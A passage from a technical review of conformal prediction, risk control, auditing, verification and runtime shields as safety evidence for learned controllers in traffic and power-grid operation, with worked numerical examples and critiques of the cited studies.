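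With three vehicles, repeated calibration without retraining gave a miss rate slightly above the 10% target. The miss rate as the guarantee defines it is probably higher, because the table counts individual predictions, while the guarantee counts a trajectory as a miss if any of its predictions at a given number of steps ahead misses. The radii started to change again when Binny and Dixit ran more rounds, so the process had not reached a stable point and the convergence theorem doesn't support this result. Retraining gave the best results, although it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from a better predictor.

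The first round is a problem outside a simulator because it uses no margin. In the two-vehicle test, driving without a margin led to collisions in 43% of runs.

### Bounding the shift before each update

A safer procedure starts with a very cautious controller and relaxes it in steps small enough that the engineer can bound the effect of each one. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, do this for a vehicle among people or other vehicles. They run the current plan many times, calibrate a radius q from the results, and set the radius for the next plan to at least

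q + β × (largest change in any control input).

Here β is an upper bound on how far the other road users' paths can move when the vehicle's controls change by one unit. The extra term covers any increase in prediction errors that the new plan can cause. This approach is called adversarially robust conformal prediction.

The new plan depends on the new radius, so the radius appears on both sides of the condition. A computer can search for the smallest radius r′ that works. There is also a formula if the plan changes smoothly with the radius. Let κ be β times the largest change in the controls per metre of radius, and let r be the current radius. The condition then becomes

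r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|.

If q is below r, the smallest solution is (q + κr)/(1 + κ). In a simulation with small drones, for example, the first radius r was 8 metres, κ was 0.6 and the calibrated radius q was 1.31 metres. The next radius was (1.31 + 4.8)/1.6, or 3.82 metres. Going straight to 1.31 metres would have ignored how the other drones might react. If q is above r, the radius has to grow to (q − κr)/(1 − κ), which requires κ to be below 1.

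At each update, the method guarantees that the next plan is safe with probability at least 1 − α, provided that a plan satisfying the constraints exists. This guarantee can fail with probability up to δ. Unlike repeated calibration, the method doesn't have to settle before its guarantee applies. The experiments set δ to 5% per update, so after 20 updates the allowed failure probabilities add up to 100%, and the theorem no longer ensures that all 20 plans met this safety level. An engineer could fix this by choosing smaller values of δ whose sum stays low.

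#### A pedestrian and five drones

In the first test, a simulated pedestrian moved away from a car, a reaction the predictor was designed to leave out. With the extra term, the radius shrank to about 0.78 and coverage stayed at the 90% target. Without it, recalibration gave coverage close to zero in the early rounds, though coverage later recovered. A radius computed once and then fixed at 0.54 also gave coverage close to zero. This is good evidence that the extra term matters when people react strongly.

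The second test, with one drone flying among five others, is weaker evidence. The radius fell from 8 metres to about 1 metre, and the drone made better progress towards its goal. But none of the four methods compared had a collision, even those without the correction. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to the other drones, which had learned to avoid collisions and reacted little to changes in the plan.

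The proof that the radius settles requires κ below one third, but the drone test used 0.6. The proof covers the worst case, a step in which the radius has to grow. For steps that shrink the radius, the same calculation works for any κ below 1, which may explain why the process still settled in the test.

#### How large is the sensitivity?

The method depends on the sensitivity β, whose theoretical value can grow exponentially with the length of the journey. If a small difference in a pedestrian's position can grow by 10% at each step, it can grow 117-fold over 50 steps. A radius based on this theoretical value would be too large to be useful, so Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest estimating β from data. The chance that the estimate is too low then weakens the guarantee.

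The assumption that reactions are smooth is also doubtful for people. A pedestrian at the kerb either crosses or waits, and a slight difference in the car's speed can change which they do. The pedestrian's position a few seconds later may then differ by several metres, which is more than any modest value of β would allow. An estimate of β from encounters where people reacted smoothly would not account for such jumps.

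The 2026 paper extends the approach from plans fixed in advance to controllers that respond continuously to the system's state. Its sensitivity bound also grows exponentially with time.

#### The same idea for expected loss

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, apply a similar correction to monotone losses. They start from a setting λ with zero loss and collect data there. They then move to the boldest setting at which the sum of three quantities is at most α:

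- the average loss that the new setting would have had on the current data
- an allowance for having only a limited sample
- an allowance τ for every unit by which λ changes, to cover the shift this change may cause.

They repeat the process with new data until the steps become small. Suppose a grid engineer uses a margin of 40 megawatts and wants to know whether 30 is safe at α = 0.1. On the current data, a margin of 30 would have an average loss of 0.02. The sampling allowance is 0.03, and τ is 0.004 per megawatt, or 0.04 for the 10-megawatt reduction. The sum is 0.09, which is below 0.1, so she may reduce the margin to 30.

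The guarantee covers all the steps with a single failure probability δ. But τ must exceed the true sensitivity, which is usually unknown, and Li and colleagues leave the user to choose τ from knowledge of the problem. They tested the method on predicting loan defaults. A bank can start with zero loss by lending to nobody, but a power grid has no equivalent setting.

### Limiting how far a new policy may depart from a safe one

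Conformal policy control, a method by Prinster and colleagues, uses the probability that each controller would choose a given action. The engineer may know this probability exactly, even though she can't predict how the world will respond to the action. The method needs a safe policy with a risk of at most α and data collected while using it. A policy is a rule that gives a probability for each possible action in each situation.

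Let π₀ be the probability that the safe policy gives to an action, and π the probability under the new policy. The method replaces π with

min(π, βπ₀),

and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This β is a cap on the ratio of the two probabilities and has nothing to do with the sensitivity above. With a very small cap, the result is the safe policy, and with a very large one it is the new policy.

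#### A risky switching action

Suppose a grid controller can choose one risky switching action with an expected loss of 0.30, while each of its other actions has an expected loss of 0.02. The safe policy uses the risky action 10% of the time, so its risk is 0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.048. The new policy relieves more congestion but uses the risky action 60% of the time, so its risk is 0.188.

If the limit is 0.10, the controller may use the risky action with probability p, where 0.02 + 0.28p = 0.10. This gives p ≈ 0.286.

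We can find the cap by assuming that the other actions have the same relative proportions under both policies. Their total probability is 0.4 under the new policy and 0.9 under the safe policy, so a cap near 1 does not reduce them. The cap limits the risky action's probability to 0.1β. After rescaling, its share is 0.1β/(0.1β + 0.4), which is 28.6% when β = 1.6.

| Cap β | Share of risky action | Risk |
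|---|---|---|
| 0.44 or less | 10% | 0.048 |
| 1 | 20% | 0.076 |
| 1.6 | 28.6% | 0.100 |
| 3 | 42.9% | 0.140 |
| 6 or more | 60% | 0.188 |

The final policy uses the risky action 2.86 times as often as the safe one, although the cap is 1.6, because the cap applies before rescaling. An engineer who used 2.86 as the cap would get a risk of about 0.137.

In operation, the software can draw an action from the new policy and accept it with probability βπ₀/π, or with certainty if this ratio is above 1. If it rejects the action, it draws again. This way, it doesn't have to calculate the rescaled probabilities. With a cap of 1.6, it accepts the risky action 27% of the time and always accepts any other action.

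#### Choosing the cap from data

The engineer doesn't know the expected losses, so she estimates them from the safe policy's data. For each cap, she weights every past case by the probability of its action under the capped policy divided by its probability under the safe policy. She adds the unseen case with the largest possible loss B and the largest possible weight, as in weighted conformal risk control. Starting from the smallest cap, she raises it as long as the weighted average loss stays at or below α.

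Suppose B is 1 and the average losses in her data equal the true ones. With 1,000 cases, the allowance for the unseen case lowers the cap from 1.6 to about 1.53, and the controller uses the risky action 27.7% of the time. With 100 cases, the cap is about 1.10, and the controller uses the risky action 21.6% of the time.

The risk may not always rise with the cap, so the theorem relies on the cap's stability instead. If replacing one calibration case changes the cap by a fraction ε on average, the risk is at most α + max(α, B − α)ε. In the example, an average change of 1% raises this limit from 0.10 to 0.109. The theorem also assumes exact weights, which take too long to compute after several updates. Prinster and colleagues therefore treat all the earlier policies as one mixture and estimate the largest weight from a sample.

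#### What the experiments covered

None of the experiments concerned transport or power grids. Three tested policy control, and the one on medical questions tested a related method.

In the first experiment, software chose which records to learn from next, from datasets on a robot arm, aircraft wing noise and healthcare use. An artificial rule put some records off limits. The method kept the violation rate at the 20% target while the model's predictions improved, sometimes more than without any control.

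In the second, a small language model searched for better sequences in an artificial problem that resembles the design of biological molecules. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals were invalid. Limits above 60% gave slightly better final results than no control, probably because the software wasted fewer trials.

The third test was a search for the highest point of a mathematical function with forbidden regions. The method kept violations well below a 40% limit and found solutions about as good as, or better than, those of the uncontrolled search.

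These results show that the cap can control a policy's risk over repeated updates. But a violation only wasted a trial, and the risk limits ranged from 20% to more than 60%. At the strict limits a railway needs, the unseen case would take up much more of the risk allowance, and the cap might never rise above the safe policy.

### Do the assumptions hold in a physical network?

#### Known action probabilities

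Many learned controllers calculate a probability for each action, but an optimizer normally returns a single action, so its probabilities are 1 and 0. The safe policy may be a team of human operators whose probabilities nobody has written down. An engineer can estimate them from records, but errors in the estimate affect the risk. If she believes operators use the risky action 15% of the time in a given situation when the true figure is 10%, she gives past uses of it too little weight. She would then allow it about 39% of the time, and the true risk would be 0.129 instead of 0.10.

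The method also makes the final choice at random, so the same grid state could lead to switching one day and not the next. Control room operators might find this hard to accept.

#### A stationary environment

The guarantee assumes that situations keep arriving from the same distribution and that each action's expected loss stays the same. Frequent use of an action could change its expected loss. If the switching equipment wears out faster and the expected loss of the risky action rises from 0.30 to 0.50, the policy that uses it 28.6% of the time has a risk of 0.157.

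A more basic difficulty is that an action on a network changes the situations that follow. If a controller switches a line at noon, it faces a different grid at one o'clock. The cap limits how much the controller's choices can change in a given situation, but not how often that situation arises. The engineer could treat a whole day as one case and its series of decisions as one action. The day's weight is then the product of the weights of its decisions. If each of 24 hourly decisions is 1.6 times as likely under the new controller, the day has a weight of about 79,000, and a few such days would dominate the calculation. Capping the day's ratio would prevent this, but would leave the new controller little freedom in any one hour.

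#### Overlap between old and new actions

Weighting can only use actions that the safe policy sometimes takes. If the safe policy never splits a certain substation, that action has probability zero, and its capped probability is also zero for any β. The controller will therefore never split that substation, however useful the split would be. This is a sensible default, but it rules out the new behaviour that may have been the reason for buying a learned controller.

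Rare actions are almost as difficult. If the safe policy takes an action once in 1,000 cases, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 calibration cases contain no example of it. Operators could try the action more often under supervision to collect data, but doing so changes the safe policy and carries its own risk.

The weather and most demand don't react to the controller, so a grid engineer can replay last year's hours in a simulator, let the new controller act, and calibrate on the resulting losses. This removes much of the feedback, provided that the simulator is accurate for layouts the grid has rarely used. N-1 simulations of each proposed action can catch some of the remaining errors, but they depend on the same model of the grid. Replay is less useful on roads, because the pedestrians in recorded traffic were reacting to the old car and can't react to the new one.

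## Can a guarantee be maintained during operation?

A controller that changes its own data makes old calibration cases unreliable, but it also produces new cases every hour. Online adjustment uses each new outcome to widen or narrow the safety margin, which controls an average over a long period. Auditing fully checks a random sample of the current cases before anyone relies on the rest, which limits the share of dangerous cases in that batch. Neither method assumes exchangeability, and both still work when the controller's behaviour changes from day to day.

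### Adjusting the margin after every outcome

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced the best-known method of online adjustment. The operator keeps a target miss rate α but builds each prediction set at a working level αₜ, which usually starts at α. After each outcome she updates the level:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 if the set missed the outcome and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. A lower level gives a wider interval. With a target of 5% and γ = 0.005, the step size Gibbs and Candès used, a miss lowers the level by 0.00475 and a hit raises it by 0.00025, so one miss cancels out 19 hits.

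The long-run bound requires only that the prediction set include every possible outcome when the level is below 0 and be empty when the level is above 1.

1. Add up the updates for cases 1 to T. The final level is α₁ + γ(αT − number of misses).
2. Rearrange this. The miss rate over the T cases is exactly α + (α₁ − αT₊₁)/(γT), where αT₊₁ is the final level.
3. The level never falls below −γ. A single update lowers it by less than γ, and once it is below zero the next set cannot miss, so the level rises again.
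4. The miss rate is therefore at most α + (α₁ + γ)/(γT).

By the same reasoning, the level never exceeds 1 + γ, which gives a lower limit on the miss rate. With a target of 5% and γ = 0.005, a year of hourly forecasts can have at most 438 + 11 = 449 misses by step 4, a miss rate of 5.1%.

The proof uses only arithmetic, so it still holds if the weather changes, the grid company opens a new line, or the controller itself causes the data to shift.

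#### What a yearly average allows

A year has 8,760 hours, so an average miss rate of 5% allows 438 misses. They could all come in a row, which would leave more than 18 days without a correct interval.

The update limits how long such a run of misses can last. If the level starts at 5%, the eleventh miss in a row pushes it below zero, and the interval is unlimited for the next nine hours. But the method offers less protection after a calm period. Over 600 hours (25 days) without a miss, the level rises from 5% to 20% and the interval narrows. A storm could then cause 43 misses in a row before the interval becomes unlimited.

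An unlimited interval counts as a hit, but it allows any flow, so the operator has to use some other rule. A useless method that ignored the data and repeatedly gave 19 unlimited intervals followed by an empty one would also have a miss rate of 5%.

Strict targets make this worse. With α = 0.1% and the same step size, a single miss pushes the level below zero, and the interval then stays unlimited for 799 hours, or 33 days. With a target of one in a billion, it would stay unlimited for about a billion cases. A smaller step shortens these periods but allows more misses before the margin adjusts.

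Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of share prices. Coverage stayed close to its 90% target through the 2008 financial crisis, whereas using a fixed level failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae. However, they measured coverage over windows of 500 trading days, so a few weeks of poor coverage would barely affect the result.

An earlier bound for individual time steps needs additional assumptions, including that the size of the shift is known, that a hidden Markov model generates the data, and that nobody retrains the forecasting model. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) drops these three, but its short-term result still requires the distribution of scores to be reasonably smooth.

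### Adjusting the decision itself

As in dispatch, many forecast errors do no harm. If a robot mispredicts the movement of a pedestrian on the far side of a square, adaptive conformal inference still counts a miss and widens the prediction regions, which may block the robot's path.

Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, adjust the decision rule directly. Written so that a larger λ is more cautious (their theory uses the opposite sign), the update is

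λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α),

where ℓₜ is the loss from the latest decision, between 0 and 1, and η is the step size. Adding up the updates as before gives an average loss over T steps of exactly α + (λT₊₁ − λ₁)/(ηT). To turn this into a bound, one needs an upper limit on λ.

For prediction sets the limit is automatic, because a set that contains everything cannot miss. Decisions have no such setting. A train at full speed stays dangerous for some time after the driver applies the brakes. Lekeufack and colleagues therefore assume that the system is "eventually safe". This means that there are a setting λsafe and a number of steps K such that, if λ stays at λsafe or above for K steps in a row, the average loss over those steps is at most α, whatever happens around the system. λ then never exceeds λsafe + Kη, and the average loss is at most

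α + ((λsafe − λ₁)/η + K)/T.

Suppose a train controller makes ten decisions a second and the train needs 30 seconds to stop, so K = 300. Let λ start at 0, with λsafe = 1, η = 0.01 and α = 1%. Over a ten-hour day of 360,000 decisions, the bound on the average loss is 1.1%. The controller could therefore make 4,000 decisions with the largest possible loss, or 400 seconds' worth, each day and still meet the bound.

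The assumption is also more demanding than it looks, because it must hold however everyone else behaves. A robot that stands still may not be safe if people walk into it, as happened in these experiments with the adaptive conformal planner. On a power grid, no setting is certain to stop a cascade of failures once it has begun.

#### A robot among recorded pedestrians

The navigation experiment used a drone video of a busy square at Stanford University. A simulated robot that steers like a car had to cross the square among the recorded pedestrians, who could not react to it. The parameter λ set how strongly the planner favoured keeping away from people. The target was an average distance of at least 2 metres from the nearest person. All distances in the table are to the nearest person.

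| Planner | Seconds to goal | Average distance (metres) | Smallest distance (metres) | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | 8.6 | 4.1 | 0.16 | Yes |
| Adaptive conformal inference, three step sizes | 24.7 to 27.2 | 4.6 to 5.2 | 0.08 to 0.80 | Yes, in all three |
| Conformal decision theory, smallest step size | 20.0 | 3.3 | 0.61 | Yes |
| Conformal decision theory, three larger step sizes | 16.2 to 17.4 | 3.6 to 4.0 | 1.12 to 1.27 | No |
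| Always cautious | Never arrived | 6.3 | 2.27 | No |

Every planner met the 2-metre target, even the one that ignored people, yet five of the nine runs ended in a collision. The guarantee therefore can't explain why three of the adjusted planners avoided everyone. A likelier reason is that, with a large step, λ rose quickly whenever someone came close. All nine runs used the same scene and starting point. The other two experiments simulated a conveyor belt and stock trading, so none of the experiments tested the method in road traffic.

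*Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (Huriot and Sibai, 2024) combines the same update with control barrier functions, which are constraints that stop a robot from approaching an obstacle too fast. The update tightens the constraint when predictions have made it looser than it should be. In one scene from the same collection of videos, the average loss ended within 0.014 of each of five targets. From the strictest target to the loosest, the robot was in collision for 0, 0, 4, 0 and 18 video frames, compared with 14 without adjustment. Even with perfect predictions and no adjustment, it was in collision for 13 frames because it did not follow its commanded speed exactly.

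In a second scene, all four adjusted versions still had collisions, lasting 2 to 6 frames, compared with 13 frames without adjustment. Huriot and Sibai's method controls the average gap between two constraints, which is only loosely related to whether the robot hits someone. They state that it does not guarantee collision avoidance.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

These updates assume that each outcome is known before the next decision, but a grid operator who forecasts a day ahead has to wait a day to find out whether her interval contained the actual value.

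El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, show that a delay of τ steps splits the update into τ separate sequences. Hourly forecasts made 24 hours ahead therefore have one sequence for each hour of the day, and each sequence changes its level only once a day. The long-run bound still holds for each sequence, but each can have 11 extra misses. In the earlier example, this raises the yearly maximum from 449 misses to about 700, or 8%. A run of misses that starts at a level of 5% can last 264 hours instead of 11.

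In simulations of sudden shifts, coverage generally fell further when the delay was longer. It often took more than 100 steps to recover, partly because it was measured as an average over the last 100 cases.

How much a delay matters depends on how long errors stay correlated. If the correlation falls by 20% each hour, it is down to 37% after about 4.5 hours and 0.5% after 24. Yesterday's errors are then almost no help in predicting today's, beyond indicating the general miss rate. For series of this kind, El Halabi and Brandt found that small steps tended to work best once the delay was longer than the time over which errors stayed correlated.

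A single threshold that is updated with every outcome as it arrives has a much better bound. Wang and Simeone (2026), in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, show that over T steps, delays of up to d steps add at most (d + 1)/T to the gap between the average loss and its target. For a 24-hour delay and a year of hourly cases, the delay adds at most 0.3 percentage points. The method requires a known upper limit on the nonconformity score.

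#### When some outcomes are missing

Some outcomes are never observed. If an operator reroutes power because of a warning, nobody sees the flow that would have occurred otherwise. *Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading* (2025) describes a standard correction for outcomes that are missing by chance. If each outcome has a known probability p of being observed, the software divides the update by p. With p = 0.1, each observed outcome counts ten times, which preserves the long-run average but makes the margin fluctuate more. In *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback*, Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2025) maintain long-term coverage under such gaps while also using prior knowledge about the right threshold.

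*Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) leaves the level unchanged when an outcome is missing. This requires outcomes to be missing completely at random, so that a miss is as likely to be recorded as a hit. Sensors that fail in storms would violate this condition. If they failed to record half of all misses but recorded every hit, the method would settle at a recorded miss rate of 5% while the true rate was 9.5%.

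An operator may also lack the resources to follow up every pending case. Wang and Simeone's main method chooses at random which cases to track and gives more weight to the outcomes it observes. It needs to track only about ln(T/d) cases at a time to approach the target at the same rate as if it tracked them all. Here T is the total number of cases and d is the delay before an outcome is known, counted in cases. For a year of hourly cases with a 24-hour delay, the method would track about six cases at a time. Wang and Simeone tested it on medical images, question answering, image classification and radio beams, but not on transport or power grids.

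*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) covers a harder case, in which the system never learns whether any prediction it used was right. In each round, the system either gives a prediction set or asks for the true answer, for example by passing the case to a human. Over T rounds, it asks at random in a fraction T^(−1/3) of them, or about 425 times in a year of hourly cases. The gap between the guaranteed coverage and its target shrinks at the same slow rate. With 101 candidate thresholds, the paper's formula still allows a shortfall of 26 percentage points after that year.

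### Auditing a random sample

A grid operator can find the true effect of each outage before acting by running a full power-flow simulation. On a standard test grid with 300 nodes, this takes about 12 milliseconds per outage, or 3 seconds for all 268 credible outages. That is too slow to repeat for every possible switching action, so operators screen outages with quick linear estimates and skip the full simulation for those that look harmless.

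*Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) adds a random check to this screening. The method treats each new operating point (one setting of generation, demand and switches) as a separate batch.

1. Give every outage a danger score with the quick linear estimate.
2. Draw a random sample of outages without regard to their scores, and run the full power flow on each.
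3. List possible score thresholds, starting with the one that would skip the fewest outages. For each threshold, count the sampled outages at or below it and how many of them overload a line.
4. Accept the threshold if the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the overload rate is at most α. Move on to the next threshold, and stop at the first failure.
5. Run the full power flow on every outage above the last accepted threshold. Trust the unsampled ones at or below it.

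This procedure is Learn-Then-Test with the thresholds tested in a fixed order. With probability at least 1 − δ, at most a fraction α of the outages at or below the final threshold overload a line.

Suppose there are 300 outages, α is 15%, δ is 10% and the sample contains 60 outages. Among the 200 outages with the lowest scores, 40 are in the sample and none overloads a line, so this threshold passes. Among the lowest 250, 50 are in the sample and three cause an overload, so this threshold also passes. Among the lowest 270, 54 are in the sample and five cause an overload, so this threshold fails. The software therefore uses the second threshold and checks the 50 outages above it, ten of which it has already simulated. In total, it runs 100 simulations instead of 300 and accepts the other 200 outages unchecked.

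The proof treats the outages and their effects as fixed, so only the sampling is random. If more than 15% of a group overloads a line, a random sample from that group is unlikely to contain few enough overloads to pass. This holds whether a person, an optimizer or a neural network chose the operating point, and whether or not the point resembles any earlier one. A poor danger score increases the number of simulations but doesn't weaken the guarantee.

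#### Can the first threshold pass?

The procedure as written can fail at its first step, because Manoharan uses every distinct score as a possible threshold and the first group may therefore consist of a single outage. By the formula for a clean record, a threshold needs at least 15 sampled outages to pass at α = 15% and δ = 10%, even if none of them causes an overload. Manoharan also chooses the best of eight sample sizes in the experiments, and correcting for this raises the minimum to 27. With fewer, the first test fails and the software has to check everything.

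The reported savings are therefore possible only if many outages share the lowest score or if the list of thresholds starts with a larger group. Ties would be common if the score were zero for every outage with no predicted overload, but the paper doesn't specify whether it is. A simple fix is to start with a group large enough to contain, say, 40 sampled outages on average, as in the example. That choice depends only on the scores and the planned sample size, so the proof still holds.

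#### Thresholds without an audit

Manoharan tested the method on grids with 118, 300 and 1,354 nodes. The largest, called PEGASE, has 1,751 single-line outages. Manoharan first compared the method with thresholds that had the same 15% limit but no audit.

A threshold calibrated on past data worked on the 300-node grid, but on the other two, 50% to 86% of the skipped outages overloaded a line once demand rose. Adjusting the threshold with adaptive conformal inference helped, but could not bring the rate on PEGASE below about 50%. Under heavy load, 97% of the dangerous outages on PEGASE were scored as causing no overload, so no threshold on the score could separate them from the harmless ones.

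This does not contradict the long-run bound, which relies on a setting at which misses are impossible. Here that setting would be to skip nothing, and the adaptive threshold apparently never reached it.

The main comparison on PEGASE also included screens that operators use in practice.

| Screen | Overload rate among unchecked outages | Share of outages checked in full |
|---|---|---|
| Skip outages with no predicted overload | 0.335 | 0.01 |
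| Same, with a 10% safety margin | 0.336 | 0.01 |
| Threshold from historical data | 0.671 | 0.00 |
| Check the highest scores, as many as the audited method checks | 0.068 | 0.47 |
| Audited selective verification | 0.011 | 0.47 |

In the table, the audited method stayed far below its 15% limit, and the usual screen was unsafe. The first and third screens each trust about 99% of outages or more, so their rates would be nearly equal if they were measured on the same outages. The rates must therefore come from different sets of cases, and they don't show that the historical threshold is twice as dangerous as the usual screen. The table's title attributes the shift to a controller, but according to the text it came from scaling up demand.

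#### Two costs for the same grid

Two of the paper's tables give the share of outages checked on PEGASE as 0.47, while a third gives 0.23 for the same limit and the same kind of batch. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but 0.23 cannot be right if the rest of that table is. In the same table, 34% of all outages overload a line, but only 0.3% of the trusted (unchecked) ones do. Even if every outage in the checked 23% caused an overload, the total would be only 0.23 + 0.77 × 0.003, or about 23%.

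The figure of 0.47 is plausible. If the overloads were concentrated at operating points where almost every outage causes one, the software would check every outage at those points, or about 34% of the total. Elsewhere it would check only its minimum sample of 20% of outages, which adds 13% of the total. On this reading, the method saves about half the simulations on PEGASE, compared with 75% on the 300-node grid and 29% on the 118-node grid.

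Manoharan also checked how often a batch exceeded the 15% limit. The guarantee allows this in up to 10% of batches. With batches of about 1,000 outages, it happened in 5.8% of 1,360 batches on the 118-node grid and never on the other two grids.

#### A new controller on the 300-node grid

A separate test on the 300-node grid replaced the controller. The old one split production among the plants in fixed proportions, while the new one was an optimizer that minimized cost and ignored the N-1 criterion. For the same demand, the share of outages that overload a line rose from 30% to 61%.

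A threshold calibrated under the old policy then skipped 16.6% of dangerous outages, slightly above the 15% limit. With audits the rate was 4.3%, but the software had to check 84% of outages, up from 25% in the main experiment on this grid. As the theory predicts, the audit detected that the scores had become less reliable and maintained safety by using more computing time.

This is direct evidence that a guarantee can still hold under a feedback shift, but the controller was a conventional optimizer. Manoharan leaves tests with a trained controller to future work.

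#### Why a 15% limit is not N-1 security

The N-1 criterion allows no dangerous outages, but in the example with 300 outages, the guarantee would still hold if 34 of the 200 trusted outages overloaded a line. The guarantee also counts every overload equally, however severe. Manoharan recommends always checking the outages with the worst consequences and presents the method as a supplement where the rules require a full check.

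Under a stricter limit, the software soon has to check most or all outages. At a limit of 1%, it checked every outage on the two smaller grids and 76% of those on PEGASE. Randomly auditing the skipped outages can't replace the full check with much less work, because if exactly one of them is dangerous, the sample has to include 90% of them to have a 90% chance of finding it.

The 10% chance of failure applies to each batch. An operator who runs the method every five minutes has 288 batches a day, and an average of up to 29 could exceed the limit. Covering all 288 at once with 90% confidence increases the smallest clean sample needed for a threshold only from 27 outages to 62.

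The guarantee covers only thermal limits, meaning how much current each line can carry. An outage that leaves every line within its rating would count as safe even if it caused the voltage to collapse. The main results also exclude outages that cut off part of the grid, which make up about 5% of outages on the 300-node grid. The audit assumes that the full power-flow simulation is correct. If the grid model has a wrong line rating or an outdated switch position, every check contains the same error, so a larger sample does not reveal it.

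## How do conformal guarantees compare with other safety evidence?

A regulator approving a learned controller can ask for evidence beyond its record on past cases. Engineers can prove a limit on a neural network's worst output, simulate each action before carrying it out, optimize a plan against many sampled conditions, or calculate how often several components will fail together.

| Method | What it assumes | What it provides | Main cost |
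|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | Past and future cases are exchangeable | A limit on the average loss | Past cases with known outcomes |
| Worst-case verification | Inputs stay within a stated range, and the physical model is right | A limit on the largest violation for any input in that range | Computing time, which rises steeply with the size of the network |
| Runtime shield | The simulator predicts the effect of each action correctly | A block on actions that break a limit in simulation | A simulation for every decision, and a safe fallback |
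| Scenario optimization | Sampled conditions are independent draws from those to come | A limit on the probability that a plan fails | More samples for plans with more adjustable quantities |
| Fault-tree analysis | The list of failure causes is complete, and their probabilities are known | An estimated failure rate for the whole system | Expert analysis, and evidence for every number |

### Proving the worst case

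In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) showed how to find the worst constraint violation an optimization proxy can cause. The proxy is a neural network that calculates a dispatch from the demand at each node. Each neuron passes on a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero, so it is either on or off. For any fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the output is a linear function of the demand. A solver can search these patterns for the demand that causes the largest violation and prove that no other demand causes a larger one.

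Each load could vary between 60% and 100% of its maximum on seven test grids with up to 300 nodes. The proven worst violations were on average 6.7 times as large as the worst among 100,000 sampled demands. On the 118-node grid, the largest line overload in the samples was 15.6 megawatts, but the proven maximum was 510.8 megawatts. On the 57-node grid, the proof ruled out line overloads. The calculation took about five minutes on a laptop for neural networks with 150 neurons.

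A conformal bound would not have revealed the overload of 510.8 megawatts. If an engineer sets a limit at the largest overload in 20,000 fresh samples, the next sample exceeds it with a probability of at most 1 in 20,001, even if some possible demand causes an overload 30 times as large. The worst demands were at the edges of the permitted range, where random samples rarely fall, so sampling can understate the danger. But some of these demands may never occur on a real grid, because neighbouring towns have cold evenings at the same time and their demand rises together. Verification includes them anyway, so it can overstate the danger.

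Venzke and colleagues used a simplified, linear model of power flow. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, verified networks for the full nonlinear equations on grids with up to 793 nodes. An exact search would take too long, so their software calculates an upper bound, which may be higher than the true maximum violation. They also penalized this bound during training, which reduced it for voltage violations on the largest grid from 53 times the normal voltage to 0.35 times, but training took 42% longer.

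A violation of 35% is still far too large for a real grid, and Giraud and colleagues accept that the limit may have to come down further. No grid could reach 53 times its normal voltage, so that figure is probably the result of a loose calculation for the ordinary network. Part of the improvement may therefore come from a network that is easier to analyse. In 5,000 test cases, though, the worst voltage violation rose from 1% to 5% of normal voltage.

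This proof also covers only the voltages that the network predicts at each node, and the physical grid would settle at somewhat different ones. The demand implied by the predicted voltages differed from the actual demand by about 15% per load on average. Both studies assume a fixed grid layout, so the engineer needs a new proof when a line is out of service.

Verification is hardest to apply to cameras because nobody has a formula that describes every image containing a red signal, whereas an engineer can write down the range of possible demands in numbers. The largest network that Giraud and colleagues verified has 750 neurons in its hidden layers, far fewer than a typical image detector. Conformal methods need only labelled images, however large the detector is.

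### Simulating each action first

A runtime shield checks every action a controller proposes and blocks any that would break a limit. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tested one in the Grid2Op simulator. The controllers could disconnect a line or do nothing. If a simulation of the next step showed any line above 98% of its limit, the shield replaced the proposed action with doing nothing.

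In the main stress test, a line failed on a 14-node grid and the controller had to keep the grid running for 200 steps. The table gives averages over 20 runs. The hierarchical controller chooses a general switching goal, and a separate layer carries it out.

| Controller | Steps survived | Peak line loading (1 = limit) | Actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned controller alone | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
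| Learned controller with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Hierarchical controller with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The shield tripled the first controller's survival time, but average peak loading was still 14% above the limit, probably because doing nothing is not a safe fallback when an outage has already overloaded a line. In the last row, the shield blocked only one action in every four runs, so it can hardly explain the good result. Malik did not report a stress test of the hierarchical controller without the shield. On a larger grid, a learned controller with neither the hierarchy nor the shield also survived all 200 steps.

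I would treat these numbers as provisional because the paper describes the available actions in two incompatible ways and still contains a drafting note about replacing its figures.

In *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, Su, Wu and colleagues (2024) list shields among the methods that can in theory enforce hard limits, whereas a penalty during training can only discourage violations. They warn that differences between the simulator and the real grid can undo this guarantee. Tests on real equipment are rare and mostly in low-risk settings, such as building energy management.

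A conformal margin could account for the simulator's errors. Suppose the measured flow on a line exceeds the simulated flow by more than 24 megawatts in only 10% of past cases. For a line with a limit of 500 megawatts, the shield would block any action with a simulated flow above 476. As with the learned constraints of Ovalle and colleagues, the shield is more likely to pass actions whose flow the simulator underestimates, so the engineer should calibrate the margin on actions that the shield would allow. Changing the margin changes which actions pass, so she would also have to handle a feedback shift.

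### Scenario optimization uses the same argument

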